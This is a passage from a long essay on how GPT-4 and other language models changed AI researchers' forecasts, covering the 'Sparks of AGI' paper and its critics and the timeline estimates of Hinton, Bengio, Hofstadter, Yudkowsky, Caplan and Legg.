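The other was a puzzle about false beliefs. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves it to a box and leaves, and then both return. GPT-4 correctly answered that John would expect the cat to be in the basket and Mark would expect it to be in the box. It added that the cat thinks it is in the box, and that the box and basket think nothing because they are not sentient. These additions were probably GPT-4's own, but psychologists have given children puzzles of this form for decades, and the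 training data must have contained many of them.

The paper also reported that when GPT-4 was given text-handling functions that worked in reverse, it called them as if they were the usual versions. This suggests that it still relied on familiar patterns when a task looked like one it knew. It also played noughts and crosses very badly, and confidently gave the wrong gate for a McDonald's at Seattle's airport.

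### How the authors changed their own minds

Some of the paper's authors started out as sceptics. Ronen Eldan, a mathematician, used to compare language models to his wife, a psychologist who could bluff her way through a few minutes of conversation with his colleagues. He expected a better model only to bluff for longer. After discussing advanced mathematics with GPT-4 for many days, he felt he was "running out of ammo" and gave up that argument. He told This American Life that GPT-4 could do what an above-average person could do in a great many areas.

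Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, had worried that the company was putting too much money into such systems. He was struck by a demonstration in which GPT-4 answered a school biology question and then correctly explained which fact led to which. He still would not say it truly understood. Bubeck said he had never expected to live to see what he would call a real artificial intelligence. As a doctoral student, he had thought computers might master Go by about 2020 and language about twenty years later.

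These reports are good evidence that GPT-4 surprised people who knew the field, but weaker evidence about the model itself, because the authors were persuaded by months of private use that readers could not repeat.

### Objections and replies

In *The Sparks of AGI?*, Marcus called the paper a press release "masquerading as science". His main complaint was that OpenAI had revealed nothing about GPT-4's design or training data, so outsiders could not tell whether it was solving new problems or reproducing answers from its training data. He also cited a warning from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to that data, which meant a task might stop being new to the model once somebody had tried it.

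Outsiders also could not use the version that Microsoft had tested. A New York Times article, reprinted in the Deccan Herald as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, concluded that outside experts could not verify the paper's claims. Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. That made the claims hard to refute, because later changes to the model could have explained any worse answers the public GPT-4 gave to the same prompts. The authors could reply to Marcus that they had invented tasks to get around the secrecy of the training data, which is a fair answer for the unicorn, but they had no comparable answer to the lack of access.

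Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University objected to the method, saying that big companies were turning the research paper into a format for "PR pitches" (Metz, 2023, *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*). Sap noted that the authors called their approach subjective and informal and admitted that it might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation. Chosen examples remain a problem despite this admission, because a model that handles some kind of question well only one time in five has a 67% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts. Readers can't tell whether a good answer reflects dependable skill or luck unless the authors report every attempt.

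Microsoft also had a financial interest in the claim. Metz put its investment in OpenAI at $13 billion, and AIwire noted that announcing an early AGI, whether true or not, could improve the company's image. Bubeck and Lee told Metz that they had been unsure how to describe what they saw and settled on "Sparks of AGI" because it would capture the imagination of other researchers, so they chose the title partly for its effect. The investment is a good reason to distrust the title and the choice of examples, but it can't explain why GPT-4 put the unicorn's horn in the right place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had at least as much to gain from the claim, but he said within days that GPT-4 was "definitely not an AGI".

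The definition drew the most varied criticism. Marcus asked whether a calculator might also count as an early and incomplete AGI. Bubeck argued that intelligence is hard to define but that people recognise it, and that GPT-4 differs from a search engine because it can explain its answers and hold a discussion. That answers the calculator objection, since a calculator has no breadth. But Marcus was right that the claim could hardly be proved wrong, because any weakness a critic finds can be put down to GPT-4 being "incomplete".

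The linguist Emily Bender argued in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023) that the tests lacked construct validity, meaning that nobody had shown that they measured intelligence in a language model. A correct answer is much stronger evidence of reasoning in a person, who has few other ways to reach it, than in a system trained on a large part of the internet. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Metz that people readily see human qualities in any complicated machine, and that it was unclear whether anything like human reasoning had produced GPT-4's text.

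Bender and her co-host, the sociologist Alex Hanna, also traced the 1994 definition to its source, a statement defending *The Bell Curve*. That book, published the same year, made the now discredited claim that average IQ differences between racial groups may be partly genetic. The psychologist who drafted the statement had sent it to 131 researchers. Of these, 48 refused to sign, and those who did sign could not revise it. This made the statement a poor choice as a neutral summary of what psychologists believed. But its list of abilities does not depend on the claims about race, so the citation does not affect the question of which abilities GPT-4 had.

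### Did the authors think more scaling would finish the job?

"Sparks of AGI" argued that GPT-4 showed signs of generality. It did not claim that scaling alone would reach AGI. Its abstract said that more complete versions of AGI might need a new paradigm beyond predicting the next word. The paper listed long-term memory and the ability to keep learning among the things still to be added.

Bubeck credited scale with what GPT-4 had already achieved. He suggested to Microsoft Research that the training data were so large and varied that intelligence was the only structure that could make sense of all of it. Branwen had made a similar argument in 2020. In support, Bubeck described an experiment with two networks, one trained only on systems of linear equations and the other on the same equations plus Wikipedia. Both could solve systems with three variables, like those they had trained on, but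 only the second could solve systems with four or five. He thought the varied data had forced it to find more general principles.

He called this explanation of GPT-4 "a reasonable hypothesis" that might take years or decades to check. He was more divided about what would come next. He said next-word prediction might be a fine way to produce intelligence during training, but a system that plans and corrects its mistakes would probably need to generate its answers differently. To discover new facts, it might need a simulator to run experiments in, much as babies experiment by playing with a ball. He considered it an open question whether anyone could stop language models from making things up.

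Schreiner summed up the uncertainty with a metaphor from Marcus, who wrote in 2012 that Hinton had built a better ladder, but that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get anyone to the moon. *Sparks* showed that GPT-4 was much more capable than most people had expected. A reader could accept everything the paper reported and still agree with LeCun that fundamental concepts were missing.

### The argument over the label

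Within days, the paper was being used as evidence in a policy debate. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It stated that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. Bender and Hanna found that the footnote for this claim cited only the *Sparks* paper and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. The letter made a claim about AI systems in general and left out the paper's qualification that GPT-4 was an "incomplete" version of AGI.

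Later in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, went further than Bubeck in an essay called *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that current language models already had generality, the most important part of AGI, because they could handle many subjects and tasks, including some their makers had not planned for. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but is now recognised as a true general-purpose machine.

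In *Levels of AGI*, also from 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that rates a system's breadth separately from its performance. A general system is "emerging" if it matches or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person, and "competent" if it at least matches the median skilled adult on most mental tasks. They rated ChatGPT as emerging and found no general system that was competent. A scale fits the evidence on GPT-4 better than a yes-or-no answer does. Much of the dispute had been about which level should count as AGI, and further tests of GPT-4 could not have settled that.

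In March 2023, Bubeck had suggested a clearer test, which was whether a system could prove mathematical theorems that no human knew how to prove. GPT-4 could not, but he said that a system that could would leave no room for ambiguity. He thought this plausible but was not sure it would happen, and wondered how people would react if GPT-5 proved the Riemann hypothesis in a way that nobody could understand. In August 2025, by then working at OpenAI, he announced that GPT-5 Pro had improved on a result in a recent optimisation paper, although the paper's human authors had already posted a stronger result.

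Language models have since proved theorems that no human had proved, so they have passed Bubeck's test, and sooner than his cautious wording suggested. But laboratories now add extensive reinforcement learning after pre-training, so this success does not show that a larger GPT-4 built in the same way would have passed.

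## Why did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shorten their estimates?

Hinton and Bengio helped develop the methods behind GPT-4 and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's top prize, with LeCun. Both had long thought that human-level AI was decades away, but by the summer of 2023 each estimated 5 to 20 years. Hinton changed his mind mainly because of an argument about computers and brains, apparently before OpenAI released GPT-4. Bengio changed his because of ChatGPT and then GPT-4, and also because of his own research into what those models lacked.

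### Hinton's estimate moved before GPT-4's release

Hinton took up neural networks to understand the brain, and for fifty years he assumed that making them more like the brain would make them better. In a 2023 talk described by the New Statesman, he said he had long believed that computers could not surpass biological intelligence, but had changed his mind "a few months ago". He had not expected the method that trains neural networks to outperform a brain that had evolved over millions of years.

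In an interview that CBS (2023) broadcast on 25 March, Hinton said that until quite recently he had expected "general purpose AI" in 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might take 20 years or less. The interviewer, Brook Silva-Braga, asked whether five years was a silly estimate. Hinton would not completely rule it out, although a few years earlier he would have said "no way".

Hinton may have given his new estimate before GPT-4's release, rather than in reaction to it. The interview was broadcast eleven days after the release, but according to a copy of the video's description reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Silva-Braga interviewed him on 1 March, almost two weeks before the release. CBS's programme page gives only the broadcast date, so the earlier date depends on the repost.

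Other accounts also place Hinton's change of mind in early 2023. A profile in Time (2023) described a "slow eureka moment" that he had during February. In May 2024 he told an audience that he became acutely aware of the danger at the beginning of 2023, according to the automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024). Around March he began talking to other people who were frightened, and they encouraged him to go public. He could have used GPT-4 without knowing it, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot had been running on the model since February. But when he explains his change of mind, he usually names Google's PaLM.

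Hinton announced at the start of May that he was leaving Google, which looked like a response to GPT-4. He later gave several reasons, including that he was 75 and had decided to retire at that age anyway. On 3 May he replied to a Twitter user who had asked how soon AI would become smarter than a human: "I now predict 5 to 20 years but without much confidence". He added that he might be totally wrong about digital intelligence overtaking people.

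That range is close to what he had told CBS, which was 20 years or less, with five not ruled out. If the interview took place on 1 March, nearly all of the change in his numbers came before GPT-4's release.

Hinton's language became more urgent. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’* (Taylor, 2023) collected his remarks from the first days of May. He told the BBC that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, as far as he could tell, but soon might be. He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether they would overtake people, and that they were already very close.

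### PaLM's explanations of jokes

Hinton has often said that PaLM, a language model built by Google, then his employer, helped change his mind. It could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long used as a test of whether a machine really understood language. "That shocked me," he told Lazarus in an interview for The Spectator.

To explain the joke "I used to be a banker, but I lost interest," a model has to notice, without being told, that "interest" means both curiosity and the money paid on a loan, that bankers deal in loans, and that the sentence makes sense either way. Explaining a joke is a reasonable test only if the joke is new, because explanations of well-known ones are easy to find online. Passing the test does not mean that a model has a general sense of humour. Hinton said in Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* that AI was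 still terrible at telling jokes, especially at landing the punchline.

This reason does not depend on GPT-4, since Google published PaLM in April 2022. It is somewhat relevant to scaling, because PaLM had about three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and Google trained it in broadly the same way. Hinton had therefore seen a larger model do something that he thought required understanding. But this was one skill, and PaLM had been public for ten months when he changed his mind in February 2023, so the jokes alone don't explain why he changed it then.

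### GPT-4's knowledge and the size of the brain

In early May Hinton also used GPT-4 itself to compare language models with the brain. A network's parameters correspond roughly to the strengths of the connections between neurons. He told MIT Technology Review that the brain has 100 trillion connections and that the largest language models had a trillion at most. Yet he said GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person, so perhaps it had "a much better learning algorithm than us", as quoted in AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*. At a conference the same week he put the figure at a thousand times, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

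Nobody can measure knowledge precisely enough to choose between those figures. If GPT-4 held, for example, 200 times a person's knowledge in a hundredth of the connections, it would hold 20,000 times as much per connection. Hinton's point does not depend on GPT-4's exact size, which he did not know. At the unofficial figure of 1.8 trillion parameters, the brain would still have more than fifty times as many connections. But the comparison favors GPT-4, because a brain also uses its connections to see, walk and handle objects.

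A more serious problem is that GPT-4 was trained on far more text than any person could read. Someone who read 300 words a minute for eight hours every day would get through about 50 million words a year. Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 model, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, which would take that reader about 20,000 years. GPT-4's breadth of knowledge is therefore good evidence that a neural network can store knowledge compactly, but much weaker evidence that it learns more from each example than a person does, which is what "a better learning algorithm" might suggest.

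Hinton told the BBC that GPT-4 did not reason as well as a person but could already do simple reasoning. He expected rapid improvement because progress had been so fast.

### How identical copies share what they learn

Hinton's main argument explains how a computer can get through 20,000 years of reading. It came out of his work on whether analog computers could run large language models on as little power as a brain uses. The models needed megawatts at the time, while a brain runs on about 30 watts.

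A digital computer uses energy to make its components behave identically, so that the same program with the same numbers gives the same result on any machine. An analog computer can save that energy by using the physical properties of its components to do the arithmetic. But no two components are exactly alike, so parameters that work on one analog machine will not work properly on another. Brains have the same limitation. One person's connection strengths would be useless in someone else's head, because the neurons and their wiring are different.

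Digital machines can share what they learn during training as follows:

1. Engineers load the same parameters onto many machines, creating identical copies of the model.
2. Each copy reads a different part of the training data and calculates how to change every parameter so as to predict that part better.
3. The machines exchange these proposed changes and average them.
4. Every copy applies the average. The copies are then identical again, and each has benefited from text that only the others read.

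For example, suppose one parameter is 0.50. A copy training on text about chemistry would raise it by 0.04, and a copy training on text about French law would lower it by 0.02. The average change is +0.01, so both copies set it to 0.51. The copies do this for every parameter at once and then start again with new text.

People have to share knowledge by talking. One person says a sentence, and the listener's brain adjusts its connections until the listener could have said something similar. Bengio, who took up the argument from Hinton, gives the speed of speech as 39 bits per second. Hinton says that digital copies can share trillions of bits. Conveying one trillion bits by speech would take about 800 years of nonstop talking. The comparison exaggerates the advantage somewhat, because most of those bits are tiny adjustments that mean little individually, while a sentence can convey an idea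 that took someone years to work out.

Hinton told the BBC that it is as if there were 10,000 people, and whenever one of them learned something, all the others automatically knew it. He thought this was why chatbots know so much more than any one person.

Hinton shortened his timeline because the argument overturned his assumption that the brain was the better design. Under that assumption, AI would have to become more like the brain, and researchers might need decades to find out how. Most of that research may be unnecessary if digital systems already learn in a better way. Hinton told Time that the digital intelligence of early 2023 "may be" better than the brain already, and was "just not scaled up quite as big". His statement is close to the sufficiency claim, but more tentative.

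### How far the copying argument reaches

Nobody disputes that copies of a neural network can share what they learn, and laboratories had been training networks on many machines at once for years before GPT-4. In February 2023, Hinton changed his mind about how important this sharing was. GPT-4 illustrated his argument, but he could have made the argument without it.

Copies of a model can learn faster by sharing what each one learns, but it is uncertain whether they can learn everything that people can. They can share only what their training method is able to learn. If LeCun was right that language models lack some fundamental concept, then 10,000 copies would all lack it. The argument is a strong reason to expect that an AI system as capable as a person would soon know far more than a person does, but a weaker reason to expect larger language models to become that capable.

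Hinton's description also fits how models are trained better than how they are used. According to Brown, he said that whenever one model learns anything, "all the others know it". That is true while engineers are combining the copies' changes. But after GPT-4's release, a conversation with one copy did not update any parameters, so the other copies learned nothing from it. The Microsoft team counted learning from experience among the abilities GPT-4 lacked.

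| Hinton's reason | Does it depend on GPT-4? | Bearing on scaling |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM could explain jokes | No, Google published PaLM in April 2022 | A larger model gained a skill that he associated with understanding |
| GPT-4 knew far more than a person, with fewer connections | Yes | Networks store knowledge compactly, but GPT-4's reasoning was still weaker than a person's |
| Digital copies can share what they learn | No | Models can learn from far more data than a person, whether or not that is enough for AGI |

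Hinton's account has stayed much the same since. In an October 2023 talk, he cited the rapid advances in models such as ChatGPT and PaLM, and the ability of digital systems to copy themselves and share information (University of Toronto, *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*). In June 2026 he told the Big Technology podcast that "a combination of two things" had made him realise the danger. One was seeing chatbots explain jokes, "particularly ones produced by Google before OpenAI" (CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*). On the same podcast, he described suddenly realising that digital systems had something "much better than our brains", and went on to explain copying (CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*). He was already giving both reasons in 2023, so his later account is less likely to be a product of hindsight.

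Hinton's record is a reason for caution about the dates. In 2016 he predicted that by 2021 AI would be much better than doctors at interpreting medical images. He admitted in 2024 that he had been wrong, partly because medicine adopts new tools slowly and partly because he had overestimated short-term progress. He had also underestimated how quickly language models would improve.

### Bengio before GPT-4

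Bengio's change of mind is easier to follow because he described it step by step in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that for most of his career he had thought human-level AI was plausible but "decades to centuries away". The systems in his laboratory were so much less competent than people that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. Because human-level AI seemed so distant, he and his colleagues imagined that it would probably work quite differently from existing systems.

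Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking (system 1), such as recognising a friend's face, from slow, deliberate reasoning (system 2), such as multiplying 17 by 24 in one's head. Bengio believed that deep learning had become good at system 1 thinking but lacked system 2 abilities, which he had spent almost a decade trying to supply.

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Bengio immediately looked for its failures. He found incoherent answers, which suggested that it was still far from system 2 reasoning. But within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. He thought it had mostly mastered language and was, at least some of the time, essentially passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He had not expected this. In most cases it could also produce what he called the appearance of reasoning.

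Even so, the week before GPT-4's release, he did not seem to expect human-level AI soon. In an online discussion titled "What's Lacking in ChatGPT? Bridging the gap to human-level intelligence", he called ChatGPT a "very small step" scientifically and "mostly an engineering advance", VentureBeat reported. He said models still needed to understand the physics of the world, and he thought training them on images and video as well as text would help a lot. He encouraged companies to look beyond the immediate panic and work out what was missing, which might take years.

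### What Bengio inferred from GPT-4

Bengio wrote in the essay that when GPT-4 came out, "progress on system 2 abilities was apparent". He thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and just used more computing power, trained for longer, or used more or better data.

He had made much the same observation in March, when he called ChatGPT mostly engineering and took the lack of a scientific advance as a reason to ask what was missing. After GPT-4, that lack worried him, because engineering alone seemed to be producing some of the reasoning he had thought would need new science. If human-level AI did not have to be very different from existing systems, he also had one less reason to think it was far away.

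Bengio did not conclude that engineering would be enough. The essay also mentions arguments, some from his own papers, that system 2 abilities need missing ingredients. He also changed his estimate because he had been working for more than two years on a new way to train large neural networks that might close the system 2 gap. GPT-4 had narrowed the gap and his method might close the rest, so he realised that his estimates "needed to be radically changed". He now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

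His shorter timeline therefore did not mean he endorsed the sufficiency claim. Suppose a researcher gives scaling alone a 50% chance of reaching human-level AI within 20 years, and thinks that if it falls short, there is an 80% chance that somebody will find the missing idea in that time. The researcher would then be 90% confident of human-level AI within 20 years (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9), while thinking that the sufficiency claim is as likely to be false as true.

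Both parts of Bengio's reasoning had weaknesses. He could only guess at GPT-4's design, although later unofficial reports suggest he was roughly right. GPT-4 had made real progress in reasoning, but it still failed at unfamiliar programming contest problems. Researchers also tend to overrate their own unfinished work, and Bengio claimed only that his method could "potentially" close the gap, which is little support for 90% confidence.

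Bengio began to fear AI because he came to think that human-level AI might be five years away, not because he heard new arguments about its dangers. He had read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book on the risk of losing control of superhuman AI, before it was published in 2019. He understood the argument then but thought the problem would matter only in the distant future.

### Two versions of Bengio's earlier estimate

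In 2023, Bengio gave The New Yorker Radio Hour a different account of his earlier expectations. He said most AI researchers had expected systems as competent as ChatGPT and GPT-4 "maybe in 10 or 20 years", and human-level intelligence in perhaps 50. He said smarter-than-human AI might now arrive in as few as five years, but that he didn't know.

Fifty years is within "decades to centuries", so the two accounts do not contradict each other. But a drop from 50 years to a range of 5 to 20 shortens the estimate by a factor of 2.5 to 10, while a drop from a range that extends to centuries could be much larger. On the radio he was also describing what researchers in general had expected, while the essay described his own view.

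Both accounts are Bengio's recollections from after he had changed his mind, so they are only a rough guide to what he believed in, say, 2021. In the radio version, but not in the essay, he also estimates how early GPT-4 was. If researchers had expected a system like it in 10 to 20 years, it arrived 10 to 20 years early. Subtracting that from a 50-year estimate leaves 30 to 40 years, so GPT-4's early arrival would not by itself justify a range of 5 to 20 years. Bengio must also have expected faster progress from then on, or believed that less remained to be done than he had thought.

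He warned that psychology might be distorting the debate. He told the programme that researchers are more comfortable believing their work is good for humanity than thinking it could be really destructive, and that this was one reason the field had not seen the risk earlier. In the essay, he accepted that biases were probably still affecting his own thinking.

### Same range, different confidence

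In September 2023, Time reported that Hinton and Bengio estimated that AI would outperform people at all tasks within 5 to 20 years. Bengio said they had reached the same or very similar conclusions "without talking to each other".

Hinton and Bengio's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They had watched the same few models, and by August Bengio was citing Hinton's May talk on why human-level AI would quickly become superhuman. Although they gave the same range, Bengio was 90% confident in it, whereas Hinton offered it without much confidence and by late 2024 put its probability at only 50%.

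In December 2024, while in Stockholm to receive the Nobel Prize in Physics, Hinton said there was a 50% chance of AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, according to Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. He then remembered that this had been his guess a year earlier and changed it to 4 to 19 years, which kept the predicted dates the same.

| Date | Forecaster | Event | Estimate | In calendar years |
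|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Hinton | General-purpose AI | 20 years or less, down from 20 to 50 | By 2043 |
| May 2023 | Hinton | AI smarter than a human | 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence" | 2028 to 2043 |
| August 2023 | Bengio | Human-level AI | 5 to 20 years, 90% confidence | 2028 to 2043 |
| December 2024 | Hinton | AI smarter than people | 4 to 19 years, 50% chance | 2028 to 2043 |
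| November 2026 | Hinton | AI smarter than people | Perhaps within 10 years | By 2036 |

### What they have said since

By April 2025 Hinton was saying that AI had developed "even faster than [he] thought" (CBS, 2025). In mid-2026, aged 78, he predicted at a conference in New York that AI would surpass human intelligence in his lifetime (TechNews, *AI 是新實體還是預測工具*, 2026).

Hinton's most recent estimate is from November 2026. He had been telling people that AI would become smarter than them, perhaps within 10 years, according to *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026), which quotes him in Danish from a report in The Telegraph. He then attended lectures by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano said it might happen within 18 months, which Hinton called frightening, though he did not say he agreed.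 *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported that Hinton conceded at the event in Toronto that superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, was closer than he had ever believed.

Counted from November 2026, Hinton's "perhaps within 10 years" runs to 2036, about the middle of the range he gave in May 2023. His numbers have therefore changed much less since GPT-4 than his language suggests. The phrase doesn't give a probability, though, so he may have become more confident about the earlier dates without saying so.

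Some of his other recent figures are about risk or preparation but are easy to mistake for timelines. In October 2026 he told the BBC's Newsnight that a 10% risk of AI causing human extinction within ten years was not an unreasonable estimate, according to Benčić's *Čuveni nobelovac* (2026). That estimate implies at least a 10% chance of sufficiently powerful AI in that time, but the chance could be far higher. In another interview that month he said that governments might have only one or two years left to prepare, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). That is a deadline for regulation and safety testing, which he could set even if he expected superintelligence much later.

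In September 2026, Hinton and Bengio signed a paper, along with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, about what may happen when AI systems do AI research. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, the signatories warned that automating the research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one more quickly. This warning is compatible with many dates, so it does not replace the range Bengio gave in 2023.

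In the CBS interview in March 2023, Silva-Braga asked whether computers were close to having their own ideas for improving themselves, and Hinton said they might be. By October 2026 he had some experience of this himself. He had given one of OpenAI's GPT models a thirty-year-old idea of his for an algorithm, and within minutes it designed the experiments, ran the code and reported the results, work that would once have taken him a week. He still had to choose the question and decide what the results meant.

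In 2023, Bengio left open whether scaling lacks some ingredient of system 2 reasoning. If it does, AI systems that automate research could also help look for it.

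## Which other researchers changed their minds, and which did not?

Hinton and Bengio shortened their timelines without saying that scaling would be enough to reach AGI. So did the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had once expected AGI to take hundreds of years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that superhuman AI could kill everyone, gave no date but said the existing method had gone further than he expected. Others, such as DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, kept their earlier dates after seeing GPT-4.

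### Hofstadter and the end of "hundreds of years"

Hofstadter is best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book about how a self can arise from a physical brain. He learned to program around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program, and he came to see AI as the art of making rigid systems act as if they were fluid. He told Amy Jo Kim in the podcast episode *Doug Hofstadter* that he had expected it to take hundreds of years to build anything remotely like a human mind. He thought computers could match people in principle, but that this was too far off to worry him.

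By the time of that interview, on 29 June 2023, he feared that AI would soon "eclipse" humanity. Part of him thought this would happen in five years, part thought 20, and part had no idea. He said he thought about it practically every day and that it depressed him.

GPT-4 was only the latest of Hofstadter's reasons. He listed Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, then programs that beat the best Go players, then machine translation, and finally chatbots that could answer hard questions and write poetry. His public position changed abruptly, as he had strongly criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3, but his fears had been growing for years. Gwern Branwen, who drew attention to the interview in *Douglas Hofstadter Changes His Mind on Deep Learning & AI Risk*, wrote that Hofstadter had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014.

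In the 1960s he wrote a program that produced grammatical sentences from random words, and he asked himself why its words meant nothing while his own did. He decided that symbols have meaning when they consistently track things in the world. He had seen ChatGPT make mistakes, such as "proving" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false for 4. But its words tracked the world well enough that he felt he had to grant that they had some meaning, and then that ChatGPT had some thought and some degree of consciousness.

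Hofstadter was also surprised that such systems use feed-forward networks, in which signals travel from input to output without looping back. He had believed that deep thinking required such loops, and dropping that requirement is the part of his account most relevant to scaling. However, a language model does have a kind of loop, since each token it writes becomes part of its next input. Hofstadter also never said that larger versions of these networks would be enough.

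Hofstadter still did not trust the systems he feared. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes him calling it "a deep mistake" to treat programs with no experience beyond text as perfectly reliable authorities about the world. This is consistent with his new timeline, which concerns what later systems will be able to do.

### Yudkowsky had expected another discovery

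Yudkowsky's remarks to the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2023 are among the few from that year that directly address whether scaling is enough. Readers transcribed part of the conversation in *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*.

He had expected AI to advance through a series of discoveries, one of which was the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models. Researchers, he expected, would build bigger transformers, somebody would make a final discovery, and the result would clearly be a general intelligence. Instead, he thought, OpenAI had built GPT-4 with "probably basically the same architecture" as GPT-3 and perhaps 20 times as much computing power, and it was "maybe just barely a general intelligence". In another interview around the same time, he said that GPT-4 was in some ways a bit beyond where he had thought this approach would scale.

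GPT-4 showed him that the existing method had gone further than he expected without the final discovery, and it made the approach to general intelligence look more gradual. He said that GPT-5 might be more unmistakably general if this was how things were scaling, but he did not claim that scaling would be enough to reach general intelligence. He said he was trying not to be wrong in the same way again. He also dismissed people who said AGI was 50 years away, because he said they could not possibly know.

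His reasoning depended on guesses about GPT-4's secret design. Later estimates suggest that computing power increased more than he supposed, but unofficial reports about the design do not describe the kind of discovery he had been waiting for.

One reader of the transcript could not see why Yudkowsky had changed his mind. This reader argued that newer GPT models would of course imitate intelligence more closely, but that nothing new can come from imitation alone. Another reader recalled an answer from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that a model that predicted the best experts in every field would need all their abilities, and by combining them might go beyond any single person. Both readers could accept that GPT-4 was a much better imitator than GPT-3, so its release could not settle their disagreement.

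### Caplan's exam bet

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University rather than an AI researcher, wrote down his forecast and bet money on it. He had a record of winning such bets, according to The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023).

In January 2023 Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest labour economics exam. He had predicted a C-minus, his usual grade for students who repeat slogans without understanding them, but he reported in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* that it scored 31 out of 100. He then bet $500 against Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI. Barnett wins if, by 30 January 2029, he finds an AI that earns an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent exams, with one attempt at each. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan estimated that at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver, and he saw no good reason to treat AI as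 an exception. A reader replied that someone who reasons this way will be right 95% of the time but will miss every technology that transforms the world.

In March GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73, which was an A and would have ranked fourth in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He concluded that base rates had "clearly failed" him.

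Judging by his numbers, Caplan moved a long way. If an AI had a 50% chance of an A on each of six exams, and the results were independent, it would have a 7 in 64 chance, or 11%, of getting at least five As. Because the same AI would take all six, its results would probably be correlated, and the true figure could be a good deal higher, though no more than 50%. After GPT-4's result, Caplan put his own chance of winning at 10 to 15%, which gives Barnett 85 to 90%. Barnett also graded GPT-4's answers an A, but wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that he was not yet sure it would win him the bet.

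Caplan first thought GPT-4 had trained on his January blog post, which contained the answers, so he gave it an exam for a course he had never taught before. One question described a pandemic policy that saves 800,000 years of life but makes everyone's life 1% worse for a year. GPT-4 worked out that the costs exceed the benefits once the population passes 80 million (0.01 × 80 million = 800,000). It scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class, and in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan (2023) compared himself to doubting Thomas. Because the course was new, GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

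The marks still overstate how well GPT-4 could reason about economics. On the first exam it got full marks on two questions about what a named author had argued, but only 21 out of 40 on the four other true-or-false questions. In one of these, it had to judge whether mechanics' wages must rise if the government starts licensing mechanics and the quality of their work stays the same. GPT-4 answered that wages might not rise, but they would, because licensing reduces the supply of mechanics while demand stays the same.

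GPT-4 did far worse on another economist's exam, scoring 4 out of 90, according to *GPT-4 Fails Economics*. In one problem, a town's grocery stores merge into a monopoly, and the student has to work out the effect on the town's housing. In the correct answer, the monopoly raises the price of groceries from $2 to $47.50 a pound, living in the town becomes worth $20 less to each family, and four families leave. GPT-4 kept the price at $2 and wrote that it did not have enough information to answer. The two exam results are compatible if GPT-4 was good at applying a familiar idea once and poor at working through several linked steps.

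Caplan's case is unusually good evidence of surprise because his forecast was on record before the result. But the forecast was about how soon AI would pass one professor's exams. He did not give a date for AGI or say whether scaling would reach it.

### Legg's date stayed at 2028

At the end of 2011, Legg wrote on his blog that there was a 50% chance of AI about as smart as people by 2028. He still held this view in October 2023, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Google AI Chief Says There's a 50% Chance We'll Hit AGI*. He had little reason to move the date after GPT-4, because he had already expected rapid progress. He had also been publicly committed to that date for twelve years, which may have made him slower to change it.

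But language models had changed Legg's view of how to reach AGI. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that "something fundamental has changed", because researchers now had a scalable way to build models with some understanding of the world. He saw no big obstacles left, but he did not think scale alone would remove the remaining weaknesses.

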